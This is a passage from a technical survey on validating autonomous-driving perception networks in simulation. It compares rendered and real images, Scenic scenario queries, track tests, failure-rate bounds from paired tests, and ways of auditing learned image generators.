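Taking the absolute value keeps opposite differences from canceling out. Suppose a detector finds the first of two rocks only in the photograph and the second only in the rendering. It finds half the rocks in each image, so the averages match, but the IPD is close to 1. Chen and Negrut also warn against comparing average precision across the two sets, because a synthetic data set can score well by covering more variety even when its images look unlike real ones.

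Even 0.2256 is a large difference for a single rock, such as an overlap of 0.80 in the photograph and 0.57 in the rendering. Some of it may come from the small changes in viewpoint rather than the materials. Comparing two real photographs of the same rocks from slightly different positions would show how much, but Chen and Negrut do not report that comparison.

When exact copies are impossible, an engineer can compare groups of similar objects. Elmquist and colleagues compare the distribution of a detector's performance on particular objects in particular contexts. The contexts have to match because they affect performance regardless of how realistic the image is. A distant, half-hidden car is hard to detect even in a photograph, so a simulator that produced more such cars than the real images contain would appear less realistic than it is.

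#### Rendering from recordings

Rebuilding a street by hand takes a long time. Neural rendering avoids this work by fitting a 3D model, including its textures and lighting, to camera and laser recordings of a real drive. Several studies from 2025 pair images rendered from such models with real ones.

*SaLF* (2025) runs the same driving software on real and simulated sensor data from 187 highway sequences and measures three differences. It scores the detections from the simulated data against those from the real data, which it treats as correct. It also measures the distance between other vehicles' predicted and true paths, and the distance between the endpoints of the car's five-second plans on real and simulated data. SaLF had a smaller gap than UniSim, an earlier neural simulator, on all three measures. But the plans did not affect the images that followed, so small differences could not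 build up as they would in a closed loop.

*RealEngine* (2025) scores the driving plans made from real and reconstructed data and defines the gap as

gap = |real score − simulated score| / the larger of the two.

The gap was about 1 per cent. If the scores are averages over many scenes, it may hide disagreements on individual scenes. For example, a planner that fails in ten real scenes and in the simulated versions of ten others would have a gap of zero.

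*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) lets differences accumulate as it reruns 50 recorded clips, in which the car follows another vehicle or another vehicle cuts in. It measures how far the simulated car drifts from the path the real car took. Errors in the simulated traffic and vehicle dynamics also cause drift, so the study repeats the runs with the original perception results in place of the rendered images. Any additional drift in the full simulation can then be attributed to the images and the network's response to them.

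A recording shows the street only from where the car drove, and a closed-loop test may take the car elsewhere. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses two sets of rendered views to test a planner trained on real data. Perception scores changed little between the sets, while planning scores fell more. The paper attributes this drop to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations rather than mainly to faults in the rendering. If so, the drop is an effect of the scene's content and could also occur on a real road.

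### Image similarity

Many studies of rendering report a similarity score instead of testing a perception network. The structural similarity index (SSIM), for example, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Such scores are quick to calculate, but the weight they give each region of the image is unrelated to the network's task. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high fills only 0.17 per cent of a 1000 by 600 pixel image, so removing him hardly changes the score. A slight change in brightness affects every pixel but may not affect the detector.

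In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) found a case where similarity and network output gave opposite results. They used 96 image pairs from KITTI, a set of real driving images, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of the same drives in a simulator. Ten learned generators produced further versions of the scenes. The researchers ran three fixed networks on the real and generated images, one each for estimating the steering angle, marking the drivable area and marking lane lines. The table compares two of the generators, and higher values are better throughout.

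| Generator | SSIM | Agreement on drivable area | Agreement on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Trained with feedback from the steering network | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

Safaei and colleagues classed the second generator as a failure because its images were so poor. Its images still gave the best agreement with the real images on the drivable area, though not on steering. The comparison is weakened because SSIM measures similarity to the Virtual KITTI image, while the other columns measure agreement with the real one. Even so, someone using SSIM to choose a generator for testing the drivable-area network would have rejected the one with the best agreement.

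A similarity score can be useful once an engineer has checked it on pairs of real and rendered images. She can sort the pairs by score and see whether her network's results on the two images differ more often when similarity is low. If they do, she can use the score to flag suspect images in a larger set. She has to repeat the check for each network, as the last two columns of the table show.

Agreement in output is also a limited measure, because a network might give the same answer for different reasons. Safaei and colleagues searched for small changes to each image that shifted the network's output by a set amount. They treated the pixels that changed most as decisive and compared maps of these pixels between the real and generated images. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the generated image ranked well on similarity and output agreement, but its map differed greatly from the real image's.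 A steering network, for example, might use the lane markings in one image and the sky in the other.

The number 426 depends on the researchers' thresholds, and for two of the networks, the rankings of the generators changed with the method used to make the maps. The maps are therefore better for selecting images to inspect than for ranking simulators. They still give a reason for caution about a small set of pairs, because if the network relies on the sky in rendered images, its answers may agree on 96 pairs and then differ under another sky.

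### Finding simulated failures in real data

Engineers who have found a failure in simulation may already have a photograph of the same situation among millions of recorded images. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the scenario program to search for matching images. Its algorithm takes a Scenic program and the labels of a real image, and checks whether the program could have generated that arrangement of objects. Engineers can then run their network on the matching images and compare its failure rate with the rate in simulation.

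Suppose the program places the camera car on the road and a second car 4 to 10 metres ahead, outside any intersection. The algorithm first checks whether the camera car's recorded position is on the road. It fixes that position, checks whether the car's heading is possible there, and goes on to the second car. Finally, it checks the `require` statements. At each step, a solver decides whether any values of the program's random variables could produce the recorded value. Checking one feature at a time keeps the formulas small enough to solve.

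Programs written for simulation may need wider ranges before they can be used to query real data. Scenic's cars face exactly along the road by default, but almost no real car does, so Kim and colleagues allowed the camera car to deviate by up to 15 degrees.

They tested the query on 700 images from nuScenes, a set of labelled driving recordings, with five scenarios:

| Scenario | Images that three people all selected | Images that the query found |
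|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against the traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The query found every image that the people had agreed on. The people had overlooked 8 of the 16 extra pedestrian images. The other 8 were false matches caused by wrong labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection instead of on the pavement beside it.

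The later study by Kim and colleagues extended the query to video. The algorithm gave the right answer for 80 per cent of 20 short videos, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-4o and 45 per cent for Claude 3.5, which received a description in words. Label errors again caused the mistakes. In one video, a car's label changed from left turn to right turn while the car was turning left. The search time grows exponentially with the number of objects, because the algorithm may have to try every way of matching objects in the program to objects in the recording. With eight objects, there are up to 40,320 possible matchings, and the search timed out.

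Neither study ran a perception network on the images it found, so the comparison of failure rates remains a proposal. It would also be difficult for several reasons.

Rare scenarios match too few real images to put a tight limit on a detector's failure rate. If a detector succeeded on all 50 true matches for the pedestrian scenario, the engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 5.8 per cent of such images. If it succeeded on all seven matches for the second scenario, the limit would be 35 per cent. The last scenario has no matches, so she cannot test the detector on it, but she learns which data to collect next.

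The query also accepts any image that the program could generate, however unlikely. If the program distributes the distance to the car ahead evenly between 4 and 10 metres, but most matching photographs show it at 9 metres, the failure rate on real images may be lower simply because those scenes are easier. The engineer should compare failure rates within narrow distance ranges before attributing the difference to rendering.

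Finally, the labels may lack parameters that a query needs. The nuScenes labels in the 2021 experiment gave only each object's position, heading and type. A query could therefore find cars within 8.84 metres of the camera, but it could not search for the car model in the failure rule that Kim and colleagues had learned for SqueezeDet. The photographs may also contain extra objects, since by default the query allows anything that the program does not mention.

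### Repeating simulated cases on a track

Recorded images cannot show what a vehicle would have done next, so finding out requires driving it. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took simulated cases to GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They first made a detailed copy of part of the site for the LGSVL simulator, using laser scans for the shapes and tens of thousands of photographs for the textures.

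In the scenario, an automated car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far he walked before hesitating and how long he hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 per cent broke this rule. The researchers chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a real car and a dummy pulled across the road by a motor.

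| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures recurred on the track in 5 of 8 runs (62.5 per cent), and simulated passes in 14 of 15 (93.3 per cent). In one run the car hit the dummy. Simulation was useful for choosing track tests, since a random choice of cases would rarely have included an unsafe one.

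The percentages are imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 24 to 91 per cent for failures and 68 to 99.8 per cent for passes. The researchers also selected the cases by their simulated results, so the totals are not representative of the program's scenes.

Few of the scenes that passed in simulation failed on the track, but such scenes could account for most real failures. If the two recurrence rates applied to all the program's scenes, the 2 per cent that fail in simulation would contribute 0.02 × 0.625 = 1.25 per cent to the real failure rate, and the other 98 per cent would contribute 0.98 × 0.067 = 6.5 per cent. The real failure rate would be nearly 8 per cent, four times the simulated one. This estimate is probably too high, because 10 of the 15 runs used cases that were close to failure, but it shows why track tests should include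 scenes that passed in simulation.

Results for the same case varied widely. One case had a minimum distance of 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres in five track runs. Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and re-simulated each one five times.

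The researchers compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in position or timing. The distance between the real path and the simulated ones was between 5 and 11, while the distance among the five simulated paths was between 1 and 4. A large gap therefore remained after the correction. The researchers suggest that the simulator may have modelled the slight uphill slope imprecisely, since the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one.

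The study provides little evidence about rendered images because the driving software, Apollo 3.5, detected obstacles with a laser scanner. The researchers also attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception, with four attributed to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. In the run attributed to perception, which ended in the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The tests were also labor-intensive. It took about eight people half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do around 25 runs.

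### Failures on only one side

A gap between simulation and reality can cause a simulator to show failures that do not happen in reality or to miss real failures. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors with a small model car on indoor tracks.

They tested two driving systems. The first uses a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The second uses a depth sensor to locate obstacles and then plans a path around them. Each system drove in a full simulation and in the real world. They also tested two arrangements in between. In one, the real car moved through the room but received rendered sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car received real sensor data with rendered objects added. The table shows the number of failed runs for the three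 combinations of system and arrangement that had any failures.

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, rendered data | Real car, mixed data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles in and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

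In the first test, the camera system failed only in simulation. Replacing the simulated car with the real one made no difference, but the failures disappeared when the camera images were real. This suggests that the rendered images caused the failures.

In the other two tests, the simulator did not reproduce real failures. In the second test, Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the system's obstacle positions with the true ones, and all eight real runs then succeeded. Perception had therefore caused the real failures, and the simulated depth data was too clean to reproduce them. In the third test, the camera system failed in a real room with an unfamiliar background but not in the simulated version of that room.

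Overall failure rates would have hidden these errors. Across all 29 runs in each setting, including the easier tests, 5 failed in simulation and 7 in reality. The two totals are similar, but no test had failures in both settings.

Failures that exist only in the simulator waste time and can distort training. If an engineer adds the failing images to the training set, she may fit the network to a fault in the renderer. Before retraining, she can check whether the network also fails on matching real images, on a test track or in a second simulator.

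Missed failures are more dangerous because the system passes these scenes in simulation, so no search inside the simulator can find them and engineers need evidence from the real world. They can rebuild the scene of a real failure in the simulator and see whether the system fails there too. If it passes, the simulator lacks something that matters, such as sensor noise or a background, and they can add features until the failure appears. When they choose cases for real tests, they should also include scenes the system passed in simulation, because testing only simulated failures can never reveal the missed ones.

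Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real world in all three tests. A scenario program could place the rendered obstacles while real sensors supplied everything else. However, this method requires a real vehicle and a system that tracks its exact position, so it is much slower than simulation alone.

### A bound from paired outcomes

Paired tests also make it possible to extend a bound from simulated scenes to real ones. Suppose that each scene has a simulated and a real version, and that each version either passes or fails. Real failures are of two kinds, those in scenes that also fail in simulation and those in scenes that pass:

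P(real failure) = P(both fail) + P(only the real version fails).

The first term cannot exceed the simulated failure rate. The second cannot exceed the disagreement rate, the probability that the two versions have different outcomes. Therefore

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + disagreement rate.

If the simulated failure rate is 0.3 per cent and the disagreement rate is 2 per cent, the real failure rate is at most 2.3 per cent.

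More simulation can lower the limit on the simulated failure rate, but not the rate at which simulated and real outcomes disagree. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure limit the simulated failure rate to 0.3 per cent, and 10,000 limit it to 0.03 per cent. With a disagreement rate of 2 per cent, the upper bound on the real failure rate falls only from 2.3 to 2.03 per cent. The real failure rate may be much higher than the simulated one. If the simulated failure rate is exactly 0.3 per cent and the disagreement rate is exactly 2 per cent, failures that occur only in simulation can account for at most 0.3 points of the disagreement. At least 1.7 points must then be real failures that the simulator missed, so the real failure rate is at least 1.7 per cent.

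An engineer who records which version failed can replace the inequality with an exact formula:

real failure rate = simulated failure rate + rate of real-only failures − rate of simulator-only failures.

In the 29 runs with the model car, 12 outcomes differed, so the inequality gives a limit of (5 + 12) / 29, or 59 per cent. The exact formula gives (5 + 7 − 5) / 29, which is the observed 24 per cent.

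The engineer has to estimate both rates. Limiting the disagreement rate to 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires 149 independent pairs with no disagreements. If each limit has 95 per cent confidence, the two hold together with only 90 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent overall, the engineer needs 183 such pairs and 1,228 clean simulations.

These pairs include real tests, and if all 149 passed, those tests alone would put an upper bound of 2 per cent on the real failure rate, which is tighter than 2.3 per cent. So when failures are rare, the inequality can't replace real testing of the same scenes.

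Pairs help more when failures are common, as they often are for a detector on hard images. Suppose a detector fails on 20 per cent of a very large number of rendered scenes. The engineer tests it on 400 pairs, and it fails on 80 of the photographs. In 4 pairs it fails only on the photograph, and in another 4 only on the rendering. Using the photographs alone, the engineer would estimate the real failure rate at 20 per cent, give or take 4 points. The exact formula also gives 20 per cent, but with a margin of only 1.4 points, because the engineer now needs the photographs only to estimate the difference between the detector's failure rates on photographs and renderings.

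The bound can also save work if a disagreement rate from earlier tests still applies, which depends on the pairs. For example, the engineer might reuse the rate when writing a new program for the same network and simulator.

#### What the pairs must represent

The pairs have to follow the same distribution as the simulated tests. Raising the share of night scenes from one in ten to one in two can multiply the disagreement rate, like the failure rate, by up to five. At worst, the 2 per cent disagreement rate then becomes 10 per cent, and the bound rises to 10.3 per cent. For a claim about actual driving, both the pairs and the simulated scenes have to match the mix of scenes on the road, so the content gap has to be closed too.

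The count should also include scenes that the simulator cannot reproduce. If an engineer selects 500 real scenes and leaves out 10 because they contain a vehicle the simulator lacks, she removes the cases in which the simulator is least informative. Counting all 10 as disagreements adds 2 percentage points to the rate, which is as much as the disagreement rate in the example.

Image pairs from successive moments of one drive are not independent. Safaei and colleagues took their 96 pairs from only three Virtual KITTI scenes, 54 of them from a single scene, and acknowledge that the larger sample did not add variety. If the simulator renders one street's road surface incorrectly, every pair from that street may be affected. Treating each drive or place as one sample is safer, and leaves far fewer samples than image pairs.

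The outcomes must also be of the same kind as those in the simulated tests. A disagreement rate for single images cannot be used in a bound for whole runs. At 20 images per second, a 30-second run contains 600 images. If the outcomes disagreed on 2 per cent of images, independently from image to image, almost every run would contain a disagreement, though most disagreements would have no effect on the vehicle. A bound for closed-loop runs requires pairs of complete runs, such as those from the test track.

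Retraining the network makes earlier comparisons out of date. A network trained on rendered images may improve more on those images than on real ones, which would lower the simulated failure rate and raise the disagreement rate. The engineer can easily run the new network on the stored image pairs, but she has to repeat the track runs.

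## Auditing a scenario program and a learned generator

An auditor, such as an engineer at a regulator or an independent test laboratory, must decide whether a set of test images supports a claim about a network she did not build. The images may come from a scenario program and a simulator, or from a learned generator. A scenario program is much easier to read, but reading it answers only some of her questions, and learned generators also have advantages.

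### One requirement written twice

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, used a learned generator to test a driving network against requirements based on the Virginia traffic code. The network turns a single camera image into a steering angle and an acceleration. One requirement is that it must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. Checking the two outputs is easy, but producing images that meet the precondition (a vehicle in that position) is difficult.

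A Scenic program for the same precondition, using the CARLA simulator, could be:

```
param map = localPath('Town05.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town05'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

ego = new Car
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(1, 10)
require lead.lane == ego.lane
```

Mozumder and colleagues instead prompted Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, with the text of the precondition. Without further training, Flux drew some cars driving the wrong way and changed the camera height. The researchers therefore selected the images that met the precondition from 10,885 images of one CARLA town, and trained a small add-on to Flux on them, with the precondition as the caption. The adapted model draws a different image for each random input.

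A generator can take numbers instead of words. For this requirement, it could take the gap to the car ahead and a code (a short list of numbers that determines everything else in the image). The engineer then sets bounds on these inputs, such as 1 to 10 metres for the gap and −1 to 1 for each number in the code. The specification is the set of all images that the generator produces from inputs within those bounds.

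| Auditor's question | Scenic program | Text prompt | Bounded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are included? | Two cars in one lane of one town, 1 to 10 metres apart | Whatever the model draws for these words | Every image from a code within the bounds |
| How often does each kind appear? | Count sampled scenes | Label and count generated images | Label and count generated images |
| Is the label right? | The scene determines it | Someone has to check the image | The gap is known, but the image may not show it |
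| What is missing? | Anything the author, the library and the simulator left out | Anything the model did not learn | Anything the model did not learn or the bounds exclude |
| What changed since the last version? | Compare the text, and the versions of everything it uses | Compare samples of images | Compare the bounds and samples of images |
| Can a third party reproduce it? | Yes, with the same simulator and assets | Yes, with the model's weights, settings and random seeds | Yes, with the weights and the codes |

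An auditor can find several weaknesses in the Scenic program without running it. The program excludes gaps under a metre. Its class `Car` leaves out lorries and motorcycles, although the requirement covers any vehicle. It never includes a third car, so the test can't show whether traffic in the next lane confuses the network. The learned generator's prompt repeats the requirement word for word, but the auditor has to look at the images to learn whether they include lorries.

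Reading the program is not enough either, because it sets neither the weather nor the model of the lead car. Both come from the library's defaults, the bends come from the map file, and the appearance of the road comes from CARLA. Fremont and colleagues note that connecting Scenic to a simulator also requires an interface layer, which converts each scene into the simulator's format. For TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing system, they had to convert positions measured along the runway into X-Plane's coordinates. A mistake in such a conversion would move the aircraft in every image without any change to the program. The auditor therefore also needs the interface code, the world model, the map, and the exact versions of Scenic and the simulator.

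### What a bounded code contains

The idea of using a bounded code as a specification goes back to Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. They wanted to describe changes such as different lighting, for which nobody can write a formula. They collected pairs of images of the same scene under two conditions, and trained a generator g to turn the first image, x, into the second with the help of a code z. The learned perturbation set for x is then

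S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

that is, all the images that g can make from x with a code no longer than ε. The usual pixel specification also allows everything within a distance ε, but measures that distance in pixel values. A small change in code can alter every pixel, as moving a lamp would.

Wong and Kolter proposed two tests for such a set. The first, the necessary subset property, requires that for each pair of real images, some allowed code closely reproduces the second. The second test, sufficient likelihood, requires that codes drawn at random make the second image reasonably probable. The tests correspond to the auditor's questions about what is missing and how often each kind of image appears. Wong and Kolter applied both to photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The average error was 0.006 with the best code and 0.049 with random codes.

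Neither test rules out images that do not belong in the set. A generator that could produce any image would pass the first test perfectly.

The bound ε also has no physical unit, though an engineer can relate it to the training data. In an experiment with corruptions such as fog and blur, half of the real examples had codes longer than 3.9. A claim of robustness up to 3.9 therefore leaves out many of the corruptions the set was meant to describe, and an auditor could not tell this from the number alone.

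At that bound, a classifier trained on the worst codes that a search could find got 66.1 per cent of images right under attack, compared with 37.2 per cent for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted images. The attack used the same learned set as the first classifier's training, so this comparison favours the first classifier. But the first classifier also did better on three kinds of corruption that were absent from training, with 89.9 per cent against 85.0, which is stronger evidence that the learned set contained useful variation.

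*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) calculates statistical robustness guarantees in two spaces. One guarantee gives a distance in a generator's code space, and the other concerns changes to named concepts in the image. An auditor can interpret the second guarantee without knowing anything about the generator, as long as the concepts are detected correctly.

### How often each kind of image appears

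An auditor can't determine frequencies just by reading a program or inspecting a generator. In the example program, the last line rejects more scenes on sharp bends, where the point straight ahead is often in another lane. The auditor can measure this effect by counting sampled scenes.

With a generator, she has to recognise the features in finished images. Mozumder and colleagues used classifiers for this and compared the generated images with the training images that met the same precondition. They measured the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For the requirement about the car ahead, the divergence was 0.071 when they only prompted Flux and 0.043 after the extra training. For a requirement about red and yellow traffic lights, it fell from 0.244 to 0.036.

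The adapted generator therefore roughly reproduced the frequencies in its training images. Those frequencies came from drives recorded in one simulated town, and nobody had chosen them to describe where the network should work. An engineer who wants rain in half of the images can add a line to the scenario program. With the generator, she has to change the prompt, the training set or the selection of finished images, and then count the rainy images again.

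### Invalid and mislabelled images

In the Scenic program, the precondition holds because the program placed the car there, but a learned generator may produce an image that doesn't meet the precondition. According to the classifiers, Mozumder and colleagues' images met their preconditions 91.9 per cent of the time across handwritten digits, faces and road scenes, and 82.3 per cent for road scenes alone. Some of the shortfall is classifier error, since the classifiers also rejected about 5 per cent of the original road images that met the preconditions.

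Even when the average is high, the reported failures can be useless. Another requirement was that the network must accelerate at a green light if there is no vehicle within 10 metres ahead in its lane. About 11 per cent of the tests failed. The researchers examined 30 of the failing images, and every one showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the requirement did not apply. They report the false alarms as 11.3 per cent of all tests, which doesn't show what share of the failures were false alarms. If the 30 images were a random sample, at most 9.5 per cent of the failures were genuine, with 95 per cent confidence.

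The researchers then removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and retrained the generator. Only one test in 1,000 now failed. But the requirement still applies when a car is 20 metres ahead, and the retrained generator is probably less likely to produce that situation. An auditor who saw only the lower rate of false alarms would miss this.

False alarms collect among the failures because a test fails when the network disagrees with the label, and a wrong label causes just such a disagreement. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how common this is. They ran five test generators, kept only images that a classifier got wrong, and asked two people to identify each image. Automatic checks accepted 84 per cent of the images as valid, meaning that they belonged to the classifier's subject matter. For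 photographs of house numbers, the people gave these results:

| Tool | What it changes | Recognisable as a digit (per cent) | Valid images that kept their label (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 96 | 50 |
| Sinvad | The code of a learned generator | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a learned generator | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | The outline of a digit | 61 | 9 |

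The percentages exclude images on which the two people disagreed, about a quarter to a third of the total. These images all started from a single digit, 5. The results were better for photographs of everyday objects, where each tool kept the label in at least 83 per cent of the valid images, but that test used only 20 images per tool.

Sinvad's images usually looked like house numbers, but they showed a different number from the one on the label, so a realistic image can still be a bad test. DeepJanus did just as badly, although it alters an explicit outline of a digit rather than a learned code. It keeps the original label even when the new outline looks like another digit. A scenario program avoids this fault only because it recalculates the label from each new scene. An engineer who changed a scene but reused its old bounding boxes would get the same errors.

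Using codes close to typical ones can reduce the problem. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44 per cent) when the codes were unrestricted, and 80 per cent when the codes were pulled towards the centre of the code space. The sample was small, and the restriction may remove unusual but valid digits, which are often the most useful tests.

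Automatic realism scores can't replace a check by people. Kernel Inception Distance, the score that Mozumder and colleagues used, compares a set of generated images with a set of originals. *TestifAI* (2026) found that plausible images and images that nobody can identify can have the same score. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a more informative method, asking people separately whether the image still fits its label, how realistic it is, and whether they are unsure. An auditor should have people check the failing images to see how many failures are genuine, and separately check a random sample of all images to see how many passes count as evidence.

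### What is missing

An auditor can list a program's parameters and look for gaps, but the cause of a failure may not be a parameter. The TaxiNet program, for example, had no parameter for the aircraft's shadow, which caused many of the errors on clear afternoons. The same program would have produced no such failures in a simulator that did not draw shadows, and an auditor could not have learned of the risk from the program's text.

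A generator can learn variation that nobody listed, such as shadows that appear in some of its training images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained one to draw the view from a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers meant to capture whatever else differed between the images, such as how much of a dash in the centreline was visible. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses ten numbers to cover lighting, road texture and other surroundings.

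A generator can't learn what its training data lacks. Katz and colleagues took their 10,000 training images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so a crossing or skid marks elsewhere would be absent. A generator can also miss variation that is in the data, and one of their simplified generators showed signs of this. To detect this, they calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. Large distances reveal variation that the generator failed to learn. This method can't detect conditions missing from the training set, so the auditor also has to ask where and when the images were taken.

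The same question applies to the claim that learned images are more realistic. Katz and colleagues and Mozumder and colleagues trained their generators on simulator images, so at best the generated images look as realistic as the simulator's. Wong and Kolter trained their lighting model on photographs, so there is more reason to call its images realistic, at least for the indoor or outdoor scenes that the photographs covered.

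### Comparing versions and repeating tests

If someone changes `Range(1, 10)` to `Range(3, 10)` in the example program, a text comparison shows the change, and the auditor can see that the closest cars are gone. The comparison is complete only if the library, the map and CARLA stayed the same.

Comparing the weights of two generators shows that they differ, but not how their images differ. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, therefore compare the images. They studied what happens when a company replaces a slow text-to-image model with a faster version and keeps the same prompts. For each of 48 objects and four wordings, they generated 64 images with each model, used another model to label the main colour, and calculated the total variation distance:

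TV = ½ Σ |P_old(k) − P_new(k)|, summed over all colours k.

The distance between two colour distributions is the smallest share of images that would have to change colour to make them equal. Across 14 model replacements, the average distance, adjusted for sampling noise, ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Two fast models produced fewer grey objects than the models they replaced, while another produced more. The individual images still looked plausible, and changes in standard scores for quality and fit to the prompt explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in colour shift. The failures of SqueezeDet suggested that colour can matter for a car detector.

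The adjustment for noise is important because 64 images give only a rough estimate of the share of each colour. In Yin and colleagues' simulations, the unadjusted distance averaged about 0.2 even when the two distributions were identical. An auditor who did not know this would report a change in nearly every comparison.

When the prompt named the colour, the shift fell by 74 to 90 per cent. Similarly, a scenario program that sets the weather explicitly keeps that weather when a new version of the library changes the default. Anything that matters for the claim should therefore be in the program or the prompt, even if the current default is right.

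Images can be easier to reproduce with a generator than with a simulator. Anyone who has the weights, code, settings and random seeds can generate nearly the same images. Mozumder and colleagues' extra training for each driving requirement took about 82 minutes on one graphics processor, so a third party with the labelled images could repeat that step too. A scenario program can reproduce a scene exactly, but rendering it again requires the same simulator and assets. For Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial game, that may mean finding an old release. A generator available only as an online service has a similar drawback, because the provider can replace the model.

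### Proofs that cover every generated image

A learned generator has one advantage that an ordinary simulator can't match. Because it is a neural network, a verifier can analyse it together with the network under test. Katz and colleagues joined their generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The joined network takes four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the code, instead of the 128 pixels of an image. The researchers then

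1. divided the possible positions and headings into small cells;
2. used a verifier to bound the steering commands that the network could give in each cell, for every code within the bounds;
3. worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next;
4. repeated this to find every cell it could ever reach.

Researchers used a learned generator to prove that an aircraft would stay on the runway and settle near the centre within a few seconds, whichever of the generator's images it saw. Random tests with a scenario program can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can make, which were greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels.

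The generator must also have a form the verifier can handle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that good image generators usually end in an S-shaped function, whereas most verification methods assume piecewise-linear networks. Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by training a simpler network to imitate their first generator, which gives the auditor another approximation to check.

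A more serious problem is that the code's numbers stand for nothing in particular, so the engineer has to guess how wide to make their bounds. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that wide bounds make the verifier consider many images that the camera would never produce. They removed the code, so their generator draws exactly one image for each physical state. The verifier's range for the robustness value was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that had a code.

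The drawback is that lighting and weather can no longer vary in a given state. Geng and colleagues also trained the generator so that the controller would act on a generated image as it would on the original. That makes sense for checking one controller, but a retrained controller may rely on parts of the image that the generator draws badly. An auditor should therefore not accept the old generator for the new controller without a fresh comparison.

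Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the code but gave each number in it a physical meaning, such as a lighting condition. They trained the generator on simulator images paired with the conditions used to render them. The vehicle's state determines the image's geometry, and the code can only rescale and shift whole channels, which mostly changes the appearance. The bounds on the code are ranges of real conditions, so an auditor can read them as she would the ranges in a scenario program.

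The researchers tested their verifier on an emergency braking problem. In the greyscale version, an earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the possible states undecided. Theirs used the same older generator and decided all of them. In the colour version, with the new generator, it decided more than 80 per cent of the states. "Decided" includes regions where the verifier found a failure, so the system wasn't necessarily safe in 80 per cent of the states.

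The proof also allows the conditions to change freely from one time step to the next. A system that is safe under all such changes is also safe under steady light. But a reported failure might depend on the light flickering in a way that never happens, so someone has to replay the failure with constant conditions.

Giving the code a meaning removes part of the original reason for using a generator. The named conditions are the only source of variation in Akinwande and colleagues' model, so someone has to think of each one in advance, as the author of a scenario program does. The model could produce an aircraft's shadow if the position and a named time of day determined it, but skid marks that nobody had listed would at best become a fixed part of the scene.

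### A program for the scene and a learned model for the image

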